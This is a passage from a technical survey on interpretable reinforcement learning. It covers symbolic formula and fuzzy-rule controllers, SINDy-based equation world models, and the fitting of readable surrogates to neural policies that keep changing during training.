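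Complexity is a weighted count of a formula's parts. Variables, constants, additions, subtractions and multiplications count as 1 point each, a division as 2, and an if-then as 5. The formula "2 × angle + angular velocity" has a complexity of 5. Engineers can change these weights if they find some operations easier to read than others. The search returns a series of formulas, from the simplest to the most complex, so engineers can decide afterwards how much performance to give up for a simpler one.

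### What the formulas achieved

Hein and colleagues tested the method on three simulated problems. In mountain car, a car with a weak engine must roll back and forth to gain enough momentum to climb a hill. Their cart-pole is harder than the version described earlier, because the pole may start at a steep tilt and the cart must return to the middle of the track. The industrial benchmark imitates difficulties common in real plants. Its controller adjusts three settings to limit wear and consumption while an outside demand changes. Effects are delayed and random, and the controller receives only part of the state, so it uses the last 30 observations of six variables.

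For comparison, they trained a neural policy in the same learned models. The penalties in the table are negative returns, so lower is better.

| Problem | Neural policy: penalty in the model | Neural policy: complexity if written as a formula | Formulas: median penalty in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 41.0 | 1,581 | 41.8 from complexity 5 |
| Cart-pole | 27.1 | 2,471 | 27.5 or less from complexity 13 |
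| Industrial benchmark | 165.5 | 43,617 | Worse than the neural policy, though one run was slightly better |

In mountain car, even a formula of complexity 1 got the car up the hill. It sets the force equal to the velocity, so the car is always pushed in the direction it is already moving. More complex formulas only got the car there sooner.

Hein and colleagues then tested the controllers in the original simulators instead of the learned models. On cart-pole and the industrial benchmark, typical formulas of complexity 11 or more now did better than the neural policy. The neural policy had done well in the learned models partly by exploiting their errors, which did not help it in the simulators.

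Independent runs also produced similar formulas. On cart-pole, ten runs chose the same variables and weighted them in nearly the same proportions. Two neural networks that behave alike can have completely different weights, so an engineer could not compare networks this way.

### Formulas that imitate a neural policy

Hein and colleagues also used genetic programming for imitation, fitting formulas to the neural policy's actions, with populations ten times as large. On mountain car, these formulas did almost as well as the ones scored by return. On cart-pole they were worse at almost every level of complexity, and the results varied widely between runs. On the industrial benchmark they failed completely.

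This is relevant to Rudin and colleagues' question of how to tell whether a good readable policy exists. On the industrial benchmark, some formulas of complexity 11 did better than the network, but someone who had tried only imitation might have concluded that no short formula could work.

However, the experiment used the simplest form of imitation, behaviour cloning, which fitted the formulas only to states that the neural policy visited and weighted every error equally, regardless of its effect on the return. DAgger and VIPER address these two weaknesses. The experiment therefore shows an advantage over behaviour cloning but does not show how the method would compare with VIPER.

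### Fuzzy rules and a comparison of eight methods

In 2020, Hein, Limmer and Runkler, in *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, compared eight ways to build a cart-pole controller from the same 10,000 recorded steps. Besides formulas, they included two methods that learn fuzzy rules. A fuzzy rule has conditions that can be partly true. One of their controllers has only two rules:

- If the pole is to the right and rotating right, and the cart is to the right and moving right, accelerate right.
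- If the pole is to the left and rotating left, and the cart is to the left and moving left, accelerate left.

A bell-shaped curve determines how far each condition holds, from 0 to 1, and a rule's strength is the product of its four values. The controller averages the outputs of the two rules, weighted by strength, multiplies the average by a slope, and converts the result into a force of at most 10 newtons in either direction.

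These rules are less transparent than they sound. In one example state, the "right" rule has a strength of 0.840 and an output of 1.430, while the "left" rule has a strength of 0.762 and an output of −1.430. The weighted average is

$$\frac{0.840 \times 1.430 - 0.762 \times 1.430}{0.840 + 0.762} \approx 0.07$$

The slope is 72.5, so even this small value produces almost the full 10 newtons to the right. A reader could not have predicted that from the wording of the two rules alone, because working out the action requires all 19 numbers behind them.

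One of the formulas found by genetic programming has only three constants:

$$\text{action} = 6.98\,\theta + 2\,\dot\theta + \rho + 0.94\,\dot\rho$$

Here θ is the angle of the pole, ρ is the position of the cart, and a dot marks a velocity. The formula closely resembles the solution from classical control theory, the linear quadratic regulator, which Hein and colleagues computed from the same data. The angle has 3.5 times the weight of the angular velocity in the formula and 3.8 times in the regulator. This agreement makes the learned controller easier to trust, but it also shows that cart-pole is not a demanding test, since control engineers could solve it without reinforcement learning.

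The two fuzzy methods differ in how they search. One fixes the number of rules and adjusts their curves with particle swarm optimisation, which repeatedly moves many candidate settings towards the best ones found so far. Every rule includes every state variable, so the rules become unreadable when there are many variables. The other method uses genetic programming and can leave variables out. One of its controllers does not use the cart's speed and has a penalty of 3.30 on the simulated cart-pole, compared with 2.72 for the two rules above.

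### When the search exploits errors in the model

The 2020 comparison reports each controller's penalty both in the learned model and on the original simulator. The scale differs from the one used in 2017.

| Controller | Penalty in the model | Penalty on the simulator | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear quadratic regulator | 2.23 | 3.01 | 0.78 |
| Hand-tuned PID controller | 2.03 | 3.04 | 1.01 |
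| Formulas | 1.88 | 2.71 | 0.83 |
| Fuzzy rules, particle swarm | 1.82 | 2.69 | 0.87 |
| Fuzzy rules, genetic programming | 1.81 | 2.80 | 0.98 |
| Neural policy | 1.83 | 2.83 | 1.00 |
| Q-network, selected with the model | 2.71 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Planner | 1.25 | 4.20 | 2.95 |

The planner has no fixed policy. At each step it uses the model to search for the best sequence of future actions, then carries out only the first one. It had by far the lowest penalty when tested in the model, but only the Q-networks did worse on the simulator.

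A thorough search can backfire, because the more freely it can choose, the more likely it is to find actions whose results the model overestimates. Suppose 1,000 controllers are equally good, and the model misjudges the return of each by a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The controller that looks best will on average look about 3.2 points better than it is. Similarly, a patient's insulin records might contain no dose above ten units. A neural network would still predict the effect of twenty, and if that prediction were too favourable, the search might choose a dangerous dose.

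Hein and colleagues suggested in 2017 that simple formulas generalise better because their restricted structure leaves less room for such exploitation. The 2020 figures support this only weakly. The regulator had not been optimised in the neural model, yet its penalty also rose by 0.78, so some of the increase seems to affect any controller that moves from this model to the simulator. The penalty rose by 0.83 to 0.98 for the formulas and fuzzy rules, and by 1.00 for the neural policy. The readable controllers still did slightly better than the neural policy on the simulator, but the large increases were in the penalties of the planner and the Q-network.

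Checking the model on held-out records does not remove the risk, because the check measures errors only in states like those in the data, and the search may lead the controller into other states. Some models, such as Gaussian processes, also estimate how uncertain each prediction is, and Hein and colleagues mention them as an alternative to ordinary networks. A readable controller also helps, because an engineer can examine what it would do in states with few records before anyone switches it on.

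### A test on a physical cart-pole

Hein, Limmer and Runkler also built a cart-pole from inexpensive parts. Its sensors were noisy and did not measure velocities directly, so the controller could use the readings and actions from the last ten steps, 50 numbers in all. A person drove the cart with a game pad to produce about 17,000 steps of data. From these the method learned two neural networks, one for the pole and one for the cart, and then found this formula:

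$$\text{action}_t = 25\,\theta_t - \frac{\theta_{t-9}}{0.65 + \dot\theta_{t-8}} + \rho_{t-7} + \dot\rho_{t-1}$$

The subscripts show how many steps ago each reading was taken. The first formula Hein and colleagues tried on the machine balanced the pole. This test is the closest the method has come to its intended use, because a person operated the machine throughout data collection and no untrained agent ever controlled it. But it is a single success on a harmless machine, and they give no score for it.

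An engineer can also spot a possible failure by reading the formula. The denominator is zero if the angular velocity eight steps earlier was −0.65, and near that value the formula outputs an enormous force. This may never occur in normal balancing, because the pole would have to fall very fast. Still, an engineer who sees the fraction can add a limit, and would have had no such warning with a neural network.

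### A world model that people can read

In this method, the controller is readable but the neural world model is not. *SINDy-RL* (Zolman, Fasel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the neural world model with equations. It builds on SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), a method that finds equations of motion from measured data.

SINDy starts with a library of terms that might appear in the equations, such as the state variables, their squares and their products with the action. It then looks for a weighted sum of these terms that predicts the next value of each variable:

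$$x_{\text{next}} = c_1 f_1(x,u) + c_2 f_2(x,u) + \dots + c_d f_d(x,u)$$

Here x is the state, u is the action, the f's are the library terms and the c's are the coefficients. Ordinary least squares would give almost every term a nonzero coefficient. SINDy therefore sets every coefficient below a threshold to zero, fits the remaining terms again, and repeats this until the set of terms stops changing. A threshold that is too high removes terms that matter, and one that is too low keeps terms that fit only the noise (Li, Larrañaga and colleagues, 2026, *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications*).

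Models fit to small or noisy datasets can be unreliable, so Zolman and colleagues fit 20 models to different random samples of the data and use the median of each coefficient. Where the 20 models differ, the prediction is uncertain. The researchers use these differences to inspect the models, but suggest that an agent could also use them to avoid uncertain states or decide where to explore.

One of their test problems is a cart-pole in which the pole starts out hanging down, so the cart first has to swing it up. The learned equation for the cart's position is

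$$x_{\text{next}} = 1.000\,x + 0.010\,\dot x$$

A step lasts 0.01 seconds, so this is simply the old position plus velocity times time. The equation for the cart's velocity is harder to interpret:

$$\dot x_{\text{next}} = 0.998\,\dot x + 0.063\,u + 0.032\,u\cos^2\theta + 0.030\,u\sin^2\theta$$

The last two terms add up to nearly 0.03u, because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. A reader who interprets them separately could wrongly conclude that the effect of the force depends on the pole's angle in two different ways, so even short, accurate equations can be misleading.

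### Refitting the equations as the agent learns

In SINDy-RL, the equations change while the agent learns. The agent itself is a neural network, trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. The procedure alternates between the original environment and the learned model:

1. Collect some initial data from the environment, for example with random actions.
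2. Fit the equations to the data.
3. Train the neural policy in the learned model for a number of updates.
4. Let the policy act in the environment for a short time and add the results to the data.
5. Refit the equations and go back to step 3.

Training on the swing-up task began with 8,000 random actions, or 80 seconds. Each later round had 1,000 steps in the environment and 40 policy updates, each based on about 4,000 steps in the model. The agent thus took about 160 steps in the model for every step in the environment.

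The fourth step helps correct errors that the agent might otherwise exploit. After the first round on the swing-up task, the equations slightly misplaced the pole's upright balance point because the data contained few examples near it. The agent could swing the pole above the horizontal in the model but could not keep it upright. By the 25th refit, the agent had visited the area around the balance point often enough for the equations to be accurate there, and it completed the task.

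This correction carries a risk that Hein and colleagues' method avoids. Their controller does not act on the real system until training has finished, whereas a SINDy-RL agent starts with random actions and then tries a series of half-trained policies. Needing fewer steps in the environment reduces the risk but does not remove it. These actions did no harm in Zolman and colleagues' experiments because the "real" environment was always another, more detailed simulator.

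### How much experience the equations save

Zolman and colleagues compared SINDy-RL with PPO agents that learned only in the detailed simulator:

| Task | Steps needed in the detailed simulator | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 100 times fewer | Similar |
| Propel a three-part swimmer through a fluid | 50 times fewer | Nearly 30% better |
| Rotate a cylinder to reduce its drag in a flow | About 20 times fewer | 8.7% less drag, against 8.9% for the best PPO agent |

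Saving time matters most for the cylinder, where one policy update took over four hours in the detailed simulator and 12 seconds with the equations. But results varied widely among the 20 agents trained on this task. After 13,000 steps, half of them had done better than the best PPO agent, while the bottom quarter performed poorly. Equations learned early in training can produce very wrong predictions, and an agent that learns from these may not recover.

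On the swing-up task, Zolman and colleagues tried two methods with neural world models and the same small amount of data. Neither solved it, though both might have with more data. Equations with only linear terms also failed. The task suits SINDy because the state already includes the sine and cosine of the pole's angle, so a library of squares and products can express most of the physics. The exact equations contain a fraction that no sum of these terms can reproduce, but the approximation was good enough for control.

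The agent needs fresh data from the environment regularly. Zolman and colleagues tried 16 combinations of environment steps and policy updates per round, and the ratio between the two mattered most. With only 250 steps for every 40 updates, the typical agent never reached their reward threshold. The polynomials in the learned equations can also quickly grow without limit, so the program stopped and restarted any simulated trajectory that left a plausible range.

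### From a few variables to many

The main limit of SINDy is the size of its library, which grows quickly with the number of variables. A library of polynomials up to the third degree, including the constant, has 56 terms for five variables, 23,426 for 50 and 176,851 for 100. The largest system that Zolman and colleagues controlled in their work, since published in *Nature Communications* (2025), had eight state variables and two actions.

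*Interpretable and Efficient Data-Driven Discovery and Control of Distributed Systems* (Wolf, Botteghi and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to larger systems by first compressing the state and the control inputs. Each is compressed by its own autoencoder, a neural network that learns to summarise its input in a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. SINDy then finds equations for the compressed values. In one experiment, on controlling a simulated one-dimensional flow, the autoencoders reduced the 256 values describing the flow to two numbers and the eight control inputs to another two.

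The agents needed 5 or 10 times fewer steps in the full simulation than a PPO agent. Their performance relative to PPO was mixed, although Wolf and colleagues describe it as nearly the same. When the agents observed the whole flow, their average penalty was about 17, against 8.5 for PPO. When they observed only 48 of the values, they did at least as well as PPO. With starting conditions and a viscosity unlike those in training, only the PPO agents brought the flow fully to rest. When Wolf and colleagues updated the model even less often, training failed because the model became too inaccurate.

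Compression also makes the equations harder to interpret. They are still short, but they describe two numbers produced by a neural network, and a reader first has to find out what those numbers mean. Li, Larrañaga and colleagues show how much the choice of variables matters with a pendulum filmed by a camera. The pendulum follows a very short equation when the variable is its angle, but if the variables were the horizontal and vertical position of the weight, SINDy would also have to learn the conversion to an angle.

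Engineers can also supply part of the model themselves. For a drone with four propellers, Li, Larrañaga and colleagues note that standard SINDy cannot easily discover the full equations of motion. They therefore fix the parts known from mechanics and use SINDy to find only the unknown forces and torques. This keeps the variables meaningful, but someone must already understand much of the system.

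### What becomes readable during training, and what only afterwards

SINDy-RL produces three readable models, at different times. It refits the equations for the dynamics in every round. Where the agent's observations do not determine the reward exactly, SINDy-RL also learns and refits a formula for the reward. For the swimmer, this formula reduced to the forward speed of the front segment's tip and stayed the same throughout training. For the cylinder, it changed considerably as new data came in, and its early predictions corresponded only weakly to the actual drag. An engineer can follow both the dynamics equations and the reward formula while the agent is still learning.

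The policy, however, remains a neural network until training ends. Zolman and colleagues then fit a polynomial to its actions, so this part of SINDy-RL is post-hoc extraction. During training, an engineer can read what the learned model predicts for any action, but not which action the agent would choose.

For the swing-up task, an extracted polynomial with at most 55 coefficients performed about as well as the 4,674-parameter network, and its actions were smoother. For the cylinder, the polynomial reduced drag by only 3.7%, compared with the network's 8.7%. The network had learned to switch abruptly between full rotation in one direction and the other, and a cubic polynomial can only approximate such a jump with a gradual change. The polynomial also led the flow into states that were rare in its training data, which is the problem DAgger addresses, and in those states the 20 fitted versions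 output different actions.

Zolman and colleagues could have fitted a new polynomial in every round instead of only at the end, because the learned equations can generate states for the network to label without further steps in the environment. However, each polynomial would have described a policy that the next round was about to change. They also suggest dropping the policy network and training the polynomial directly.

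## Fitting a surrogate to an agent that is still changing

In the simplest form of concurrent training, the surrogate copies the agent as it learns, without affecting its learning. Fitting a polynomial to the policy after every round of SINDy-RL would be an example. Engineers could read the surrogate while they still had time to stop the training or correct the reward, but it cannot make the policy simpler or prevent a harmful action during exploration.

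### Two sources of drift

Each training example for such a surrogate is a state labeled with the action the agent would take there. Both the states and the labels drift during training.

The labels drift because updates change the policy, so an insulin agent may later give a different dose for the same readings. The states drift because they depend on what the agent does. An untrained agent often drives glucose to extremes, so its data contain many emergencies, while a good agent's data contain few. Either kind of drift can occur alone. Only the labels change when an agent learns from a fixed set of records, and only the states change when an agent that has stopped learning moves to a new patient.

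Replacing outdated labels is easier than collecting missing states. The current network can relabel an old state with almost no computation, but reaching a missing state requires running the system or a model of it.

A surrogate for the value function also has to track changes in the agent's value estimates. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the true value of a state changes whenever the policy does. The agent also calculates each estimate partly from other estimates, so the estimates keep changing for a while even under a fixed policy.

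### How quickly the labels change

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured label drift in two agents that learn Q-values for Atari games. They compared networks one update apart and found that the highest-valued action had changed in an average of about 9% of states for one agent and 6% for the other. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000.

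Late in training, when scores no longer improved, each update still changed the agent's choice of action in about 5% of states. Training such an agent takes about ten million updates, so at a rate of 10%, its choice in an average state changes about a million times. Most of these changes cannot be improvements. A surrogate that copied such a network perfectly would disagree with it on 5% to 10% of states after one more update.

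State drift does not explain these changes. When Schaul and colleagues fixed the distribution of a well-trained agent's training data and continued training, its choices changed as often as before. They changed much less when the agent could adjust only a linear function instead of a deep network. This is probably because updating a deep network on a few examples also alters its outputs for unrelated states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes the same effect in networks that represent the policy directly, and argues that unexpected changes in values and in policies reinforce each other.

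The agent's choice of action changes less often when the best action is clearly better than the second best. Many of the changes may therefore have little effect on the return, and a surrogate that weights errors by how much they reduce the return, as Li and colleagues do using advantages, would give these changes little weight.

Changes in the agent's policy help it explore, so suppressing them to make the agent easier to follow could harm its learning. Schaul and colleagues found that in many games agents learned well without any deliberately random actions, but that performance often collapsed if an older, rarely refreshed copy of the network then chose the actions. A copy refreshed about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit. A practical compromise might be to let such a copy control the system and fit the surrogate to it. The surrogate would then describe the policy that is actually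 acting, and its target would stay fixed for about 1,000 updates at a time.

### When the states change

*Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026) gives an example of state drift in a fluid that circulates in separate cells because it is hotter at the bottom than at the top. Agents train in surrogates that predict the flow. One surrogate learned from random actions, and the other from the actions of a policy that was training alongside it.

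All the agents learned to merge the four cells into two. The surrogate trained on random actions could not predict flows with two cells, so its agents stopped improving. The surrogate trained alongside a policy could predict these flows but was less accurate for the four cells at the start, so its agents learned more slowly at first and did better later.

These surrogates model the dynamics rather than a policy. The same trade-off would apply to a small tree that copies a policy, because it has few leaves to divide between early and late states.

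### Following the best network so far

In their final experiment, Rusu and colleagues distilled a teacher that was still training. They trained a deep Q-network on an Atari game in the usual way and saved a copy whenever it reached a new high score. The student learned from this copy until a better one replaced it. They had been unsure this would work, because a Q-network's policy changes dramatically as the network discovers and masters new parts of a game.

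On Q*bert and two other games, the students reached scores similar or equal to the teacher's, and their scores fluctuated much less. However, the students were neural networks, not readable models, so the experiment does not show that a tree or a formula could have kept up with the teacher.

Part of the steadiness probably comes from the choice of teacher, a saved copy of the Q-network that changes only when the network sets a new record score. The teacher's measured score therefore never falls. If the Q-network suddenly lost half its score, the student would keep receiving the same labels. This setup avoids much of the label drift, so the experiment does not test whether a student can cope with it. Rusu and colleagues report the students' scores in this experiment but not their fidelity.

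Fitting the surrogate to the best network so far suits engineers who want a good controller at every point in training, but not those who want to monitor the agent. If an insulin agent suddenly became worse, as Fox and colleagues' agents did, the surrogate would keep describing a good policy while the agent gave dangerous doses. The score used to choose which network to save also has to reflect safety, since choosing by average risk alone was not enough in that study.

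### A guarantee for students of a changing teacher

Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2019), in *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*, calculate how much a changing teacher can cost a student. Training follows DAgger, with the student in control, for N rounds of one episode each, but the teacher may change between rounds. The theorem uses these symbols:

- $\psi_i$ is the teacher in round i, $\psi_i(s)$ is the action it recommends in state s, and $\psi_N$ is the last teacher.
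- $\theta_i$ stands for the student's parameters in round i, and $\pi_{\theta_i}$ is its policy with these parameters.
- T is the number of steps in an episode, and $s_t^i$ is the state at step t of round i.
- $\mathbb{E}_i$ is the average over all the episodes that the student of round i might produce.
- δ is the largest possible distance between two actions.

The loss of a policy π in round i, measured against a teacher ψ, is the average squared distance between their actions:

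$$l_i(\pi,\psi) = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \pi(s_t^i)-\psi(s_t^i)\rVert^2\right]$$

*Regret* is the student's total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best single policy that it could have used throughout. Against the last teacher, this is

$$R_N(\psi_N) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} l_i(\pi_{\theta_i},\psi_N) - \min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{N} l_i(\pi_\theta,\psi_N)$$

Let $R_N(\psi_1,\dots,\psi_N)$ be the same quantity with each round's own teacher $\psi_i$ in place of $\psi_N$. The theorem states that

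$$R_N(\psi_N) \le R_N(\psi_1,\dots,\psi_N) + 4\delta\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_i\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \psi_N(s_t^i)-\psi_i(s_t^i)\rVert\right]$$

The theorem bounds the student's regret against the final teacher, even though the student receives labels from that teacher only in the final round. The second term in the bound accounts for this by adding up how far each teacher was from the final one. Replacing one teacher with another changes the squared error in a state by at most 2δ times the distance between their actions. The factor is 4δ because the proof makes this replacement twice, once for the student and once for the best policy in hindsight.

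Suppose δ is 1 and the teacher in round i is at an average distance of $1/\sqrt{i}$ from the last one. After 100 rounds, the distances add up to about 18.6, so the extra loss per round is at most 4 × 18.6 / 100, or about 0.74. This bound is weak, because the loss can't exceed 1 when δ is 1. After 10,000 rounds, the bound falls to about 0.08. It is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

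If the agent never settles, the extra term does not vanish. If every earlier teacher is at a distance of 0.1 from the last, the limit stays near 0.4 however long training lasts. The label changes that Schaul and colleagues found late in training would have a similar effect. In cart-pole, with the two pushes coded as 0 and 1, teachers that differ in 5% of states are at an average distance of 0.05, and the limit stays near 0.2.

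Low regret also doesn't guarantee a good student, because regret compares the student only with the best policy of the same type. Balakrishna and colleagues note that even this policy may have a large loss if it cannot express what the teacher does. In the example with left, right and stop, a one-test tree could have no regret and still get some actions wrong. The theorem also requires only that the teacher converge, not that it improve, so the student may faithfully copy a bad policy.

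### Whether the guarantee covers trees and formulas

Balakrishna and colleagues assume that the student's actions depend smoothly on its parameters and that the loss is *strongly convex*. A plot of a strongly convex loss against the parameters is shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point and no flat regions.

A tree with hard yes/no tests violates both assumptions. Suppose a tree tests whether the pole's angle is above −0.02. Moving the threshold to −0.021 matters only if the student reaches a state between the two values, where the action changes abruptly. The loss over recorded states is therefore flat except where it jumps, so it has no slope to follow towards a better threshold. Symbolic search has a further problem, because no small change to a parameter turns an addition into a multiplication.

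The inequality still holds for these students, because its proof uses only the squared loss and the limited range of actions. But for trees and formulas, we have no reason to expect the first term to be small. Methods such as gradient descent make the average of this term shrink towards zero when the loss is strongly convex, but CART and genetic programming do not guarantee this.

*Online Non-Convex Learning* (2019) shows that average regret over $N$ rounds can fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ even without convexity. Its algorithm adds a random disturbance to the losses so far and picks the model with the lowest total. However, it needs a subroutine that finds the best model in every round. This is feasible only for very small decision trees, and CART does not guarantee the best tree.

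One student in the converging-supervisor paper's experiments, a linear policy fitted by ridge regression, satisfies the assumptions. It learned two simulated robot-arm tasks from a teacher that plans its actions with a learned model of the dynamics. Balakrishna and colleagues refitted the student after each episode, and it kept up with the teacher on both tasks. A small neural network also kept up, so strong convexity may not be necessary in practice. The linear policy is the closest of these students to a readable surrogate, but it also influenced the teacher, which learned its model from the episodes in which the student controlled the arm.

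### Refitting the surrogate or adjusting it

Engineers can either refit a tree from scratch at intervals or adjust the existing one. Refitting is the obvious choice for ordinary trees because, as Silva and colleagues note, they cannot learn by gradient descent. S-REINFORCE also periodically refits the formulas it uses to influence the agent.

A refitted tree retains only what it learns from its latest batch of data. The method in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* trains a tree directly on rewards and learns a new tree in every iteration, so each batch must be large enough to cover everything the previous tree had learned. A neural network can learn from smaller batches. A surrogate is easier to refit than a tree trained on rewards because the network it imitates still holds the policy and can relabel old states for each refit.

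Refitting can also make the surrogate harder to follow. If two tests divide the data almost equally well, a slight change in the data can replace one with the other at the top of the tree, and then every test below it may change too. A reader then has to study the new tree from the beginning, even if it behaves much like the old one.

Adjusting the tree, as Liu and colleagues do with their U-trees, avoids this. But the tests near the top are then based on the earliest data, collected when the agent was visiting different states.

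### Lasting effects of early data

Igl and colleagues found that early data can do lasting harm to a neural network. They trained image classifiers for 2,500 passes through a standard dataset and disturbed the first 1,000 passes in one of three ways:

- They began with a small part of the data and gradually added the rest.
- They began with wrong labels and gradually corrected them.
- They drew new random labels before each pass, for a steadily shrinking share of the images.

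The last 1,500 passes used the complete dataset with correct labels. Even after this extra training, the disturbed networks were clearly less accurate on new images than a network trained normally, although they were almost as accurate on the training images.

Their explanation is that a network reuses features it learned early if these are good enough, even when better ones exist. In a second experiment that supports this, networks recovered well when their early features were almost useless for the final task and did worst when those features were moderately useful.

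The damage did not carry over to new networks. Igl and colleagues trained fresh networks only on the damaged networks' predictions for the training images, and the fresh networks were as accurate on new images as a network trained without any disturbance. In reinforcement learning, the researchers periodically trained a fresh network to imitate the agent and then replaced the agent with it. This improved results on unseen levels in several games.

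These findings favour refitting, although they concern neural networks, not trees. A tree built from scratch on current labels keeps nothing from earlier training. A tree that only adds tests could have the same problem as the damaged networks, because an early test that is still fairly useful stays at the top.

### How long to keep old examples

Even a tree fitted from scratch needs a rule for which examples to include. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) describes methods that choose the model with the fewest mistakes on the most recent examples, using fewer examples when the target changes faster. These methods do not require convex losses, so they can apply to trees of limited size, provided that an algorithm can find the tree with the fewest mistakes.

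*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) splits the error from using the latest r examples into two parts. If the source of the data changes by a steady amount Δ per example, the error is roughly

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{r}} + \Delta r$$

The first part is the error from having few examples, and C is larger for more complex models. The second part is the error from using outdated ones. The sum is smallest at

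$$r = \left(\frac{C}{2\Delta}\right)^{2/3}$$

With C at 1 and Δ at 0.001, the error is smallest, at 0.19, with about 63 examples. If the drift is a thousand times slower, the best number is 6,300 and the error falls to 0.019. Engineers rarely know Δ, but the algorithm finds a nearly optimal number of examples without it.

Under this formula, a simple tree can follow faster change than a complex one, as long as it can express the policy. With C at 2 and the faster drift, the best choice is 100 examples, and the error is still 0.30. However, the formula assumes that the agent changes steadily in one direction. If the agent's choice in a state flips back and forth, more examples would help, because the tree would learn the action that most of the agent's recent versions prefer.

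Relabelling old states with the current network removes outdated labels, but Igl and colleagues warn that a network's outputs may be poor for states it no longer trains on. They compared copying a changing agent into a fresh network using a store of recent data with training the fresh network on the same batches as the agent. Both methods worked about equally well, but the store was harder to tune because a small one led to overfitting and a large one contained too many states the agent had stopped visiting.

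### Describing training with logic programs

To understand how an agent changes during training, engineers can fit a separate surrogate at each of several points and compare them. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) applied LIME, which fits a simple model around a single decision, to an agent that attacks computer networks, after 10 and after 25 episodes. In the earlier model many features had a little influence, while the later one gave clear weight to successful probing. But comparing two models does not show how or when the change happened.

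In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) compared whole policies at many points in training. They translated each recorded state into facts, using hand-chosen terms such as the direction and distance of a shelf. A program called ILASP then searched for the shortest set of rules that accounts for the recorded actions. One rule for a simulated warehouse robot is to move forward if it is carrying nothing and a shelf ready for delivery is at most one cell to the north.

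The *activation rate* is the share of the agent's actions that the rules also produce in the same states. For two warehouse robots, it rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, likely because the early policy is close to random and no short set of rules can describe random behaviour. The increase came mainly from loading a shelf, while the rates for movements hardly changed. The measure can overstate how well the rules match the agent, because it doesn't penalise them for producing actions that the agent did not take.

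Veronese and colleagues use two further measures to compare sets of rules. *Syntactic distance* is the share of rule conditions the two sets do not have in common. For example, if each set has three rules for loading and two are identical across the sets, there are four different rules in total and two are shared, so the distance is 0.5. *Semantic distance* applies the same calculation to the actions the two sets produce in the same states.

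The two measures can differ considerably. As the warehouse robots trained together, the semantic distance between them fell for most actions, but the syntactic distance hardly fell. Their rules led to increasingly similar behaviour but were still worded differently. Syntactic distance counts "at most two cells away" and "at most three cells away" as different conditions, so it can exaggerate small changes. In a simulated road intersection, the semantic distance between earlier rules and the final ones fell more steadily than the syntactic distance.

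The distances between agents kept changing after the returns had levelled off, and Veronese and colleagues conclude from this that the policies were still changing. Schaul and colleagues' results make this plausible, although they studied a different kind of agent. But some of the change may come from the fitting, since ILASP can find different rules in two recordings of the same policy, especially when the rules cover so few of its actions. Fitting rules separately to two recordings from the same point in training would show how large this effect is.

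## Letting the surrogate influence the agent's learning

A surrogate that is only trained to imitate the agent has to describe whatever policy the network learns, even if a slightly different policy would have worked as well and fitted into a small decision tree. Researchers have therefore tried using the surrogate to influence the network's training. In one method, a formula chooses the actions in some training episodes. In another, the network starts each round of training from a program. Other methods penalise the network for behaviour that the surrogate cannot copy.

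### Episodes in which a formula acts

*S-REINFORCE* (Dutta, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural policy and a set of formulas together. The network learns with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. After each episode, REINFORCE changes the probability of every action taken, according to the reward that followed it. Genetic programming produces the formulas, as in Hein and colleagues' method, but here it scores each one by how closely it reproduces the network's action probabilities in the states of the latest episode.

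Training on cart-pole lasts 2,000 episodes:

- Until episode 400, the network learns alone.
- From episode 400, the search fits new formulas every ten episodes.
- Between episodes 500 and 1,800, the current formulas choose the actions in every tenth episode, about 130 in all.
- In the last 200 episodes, the network chooses all the actions again.

The network also learns from the episodes in which the formulas acted. Because these actions came from a different policy, the update has to correct for how often each policy would have chosen them:

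$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\tilde\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,G_t\right]$$

Here π is the network's policy, π̃ is the formulas' policy, and $G_t$ is the discounted reward from step t onwards. The term $\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to change the network's parameters to make action $a_t$ more likely. The fraction, called an *importance weight*, keeps actions that the formulas choose often from counting too much.

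### Why the weights are delicate

Suppose the network pushes left with probability 0.6. If the formula does so with probability 0.8, each push to the left has a weight of 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If the formula's probability is 0.05, the weight is 0.6/0.05, or 12.

Both weights are correct on average, but one causes much more noise than the other. If a push to the left earns 1 point and a push to the right earns nothing, the network's true average is 0.6 points.

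| Who chooses the action | Probability of left | Weight of left | Variance of the estimate from one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.6 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Well-fitted formula | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Badly fitted formula | 0.05 | 12 | 6.84 |

The well-fitted formula gives a more precise estimate than the network itself because it tries the rewarding action more often. With the badly fitted formula, 19 out of 20 actions give an estimate of 0 and the other gives 12. Matching the precision obtained with the network's own actions would take more than 28 times as many episodes. Dutta and colleagues derive the same condition in general form and conclude that the formulas should choose actions only once the agent is earning good rewards.

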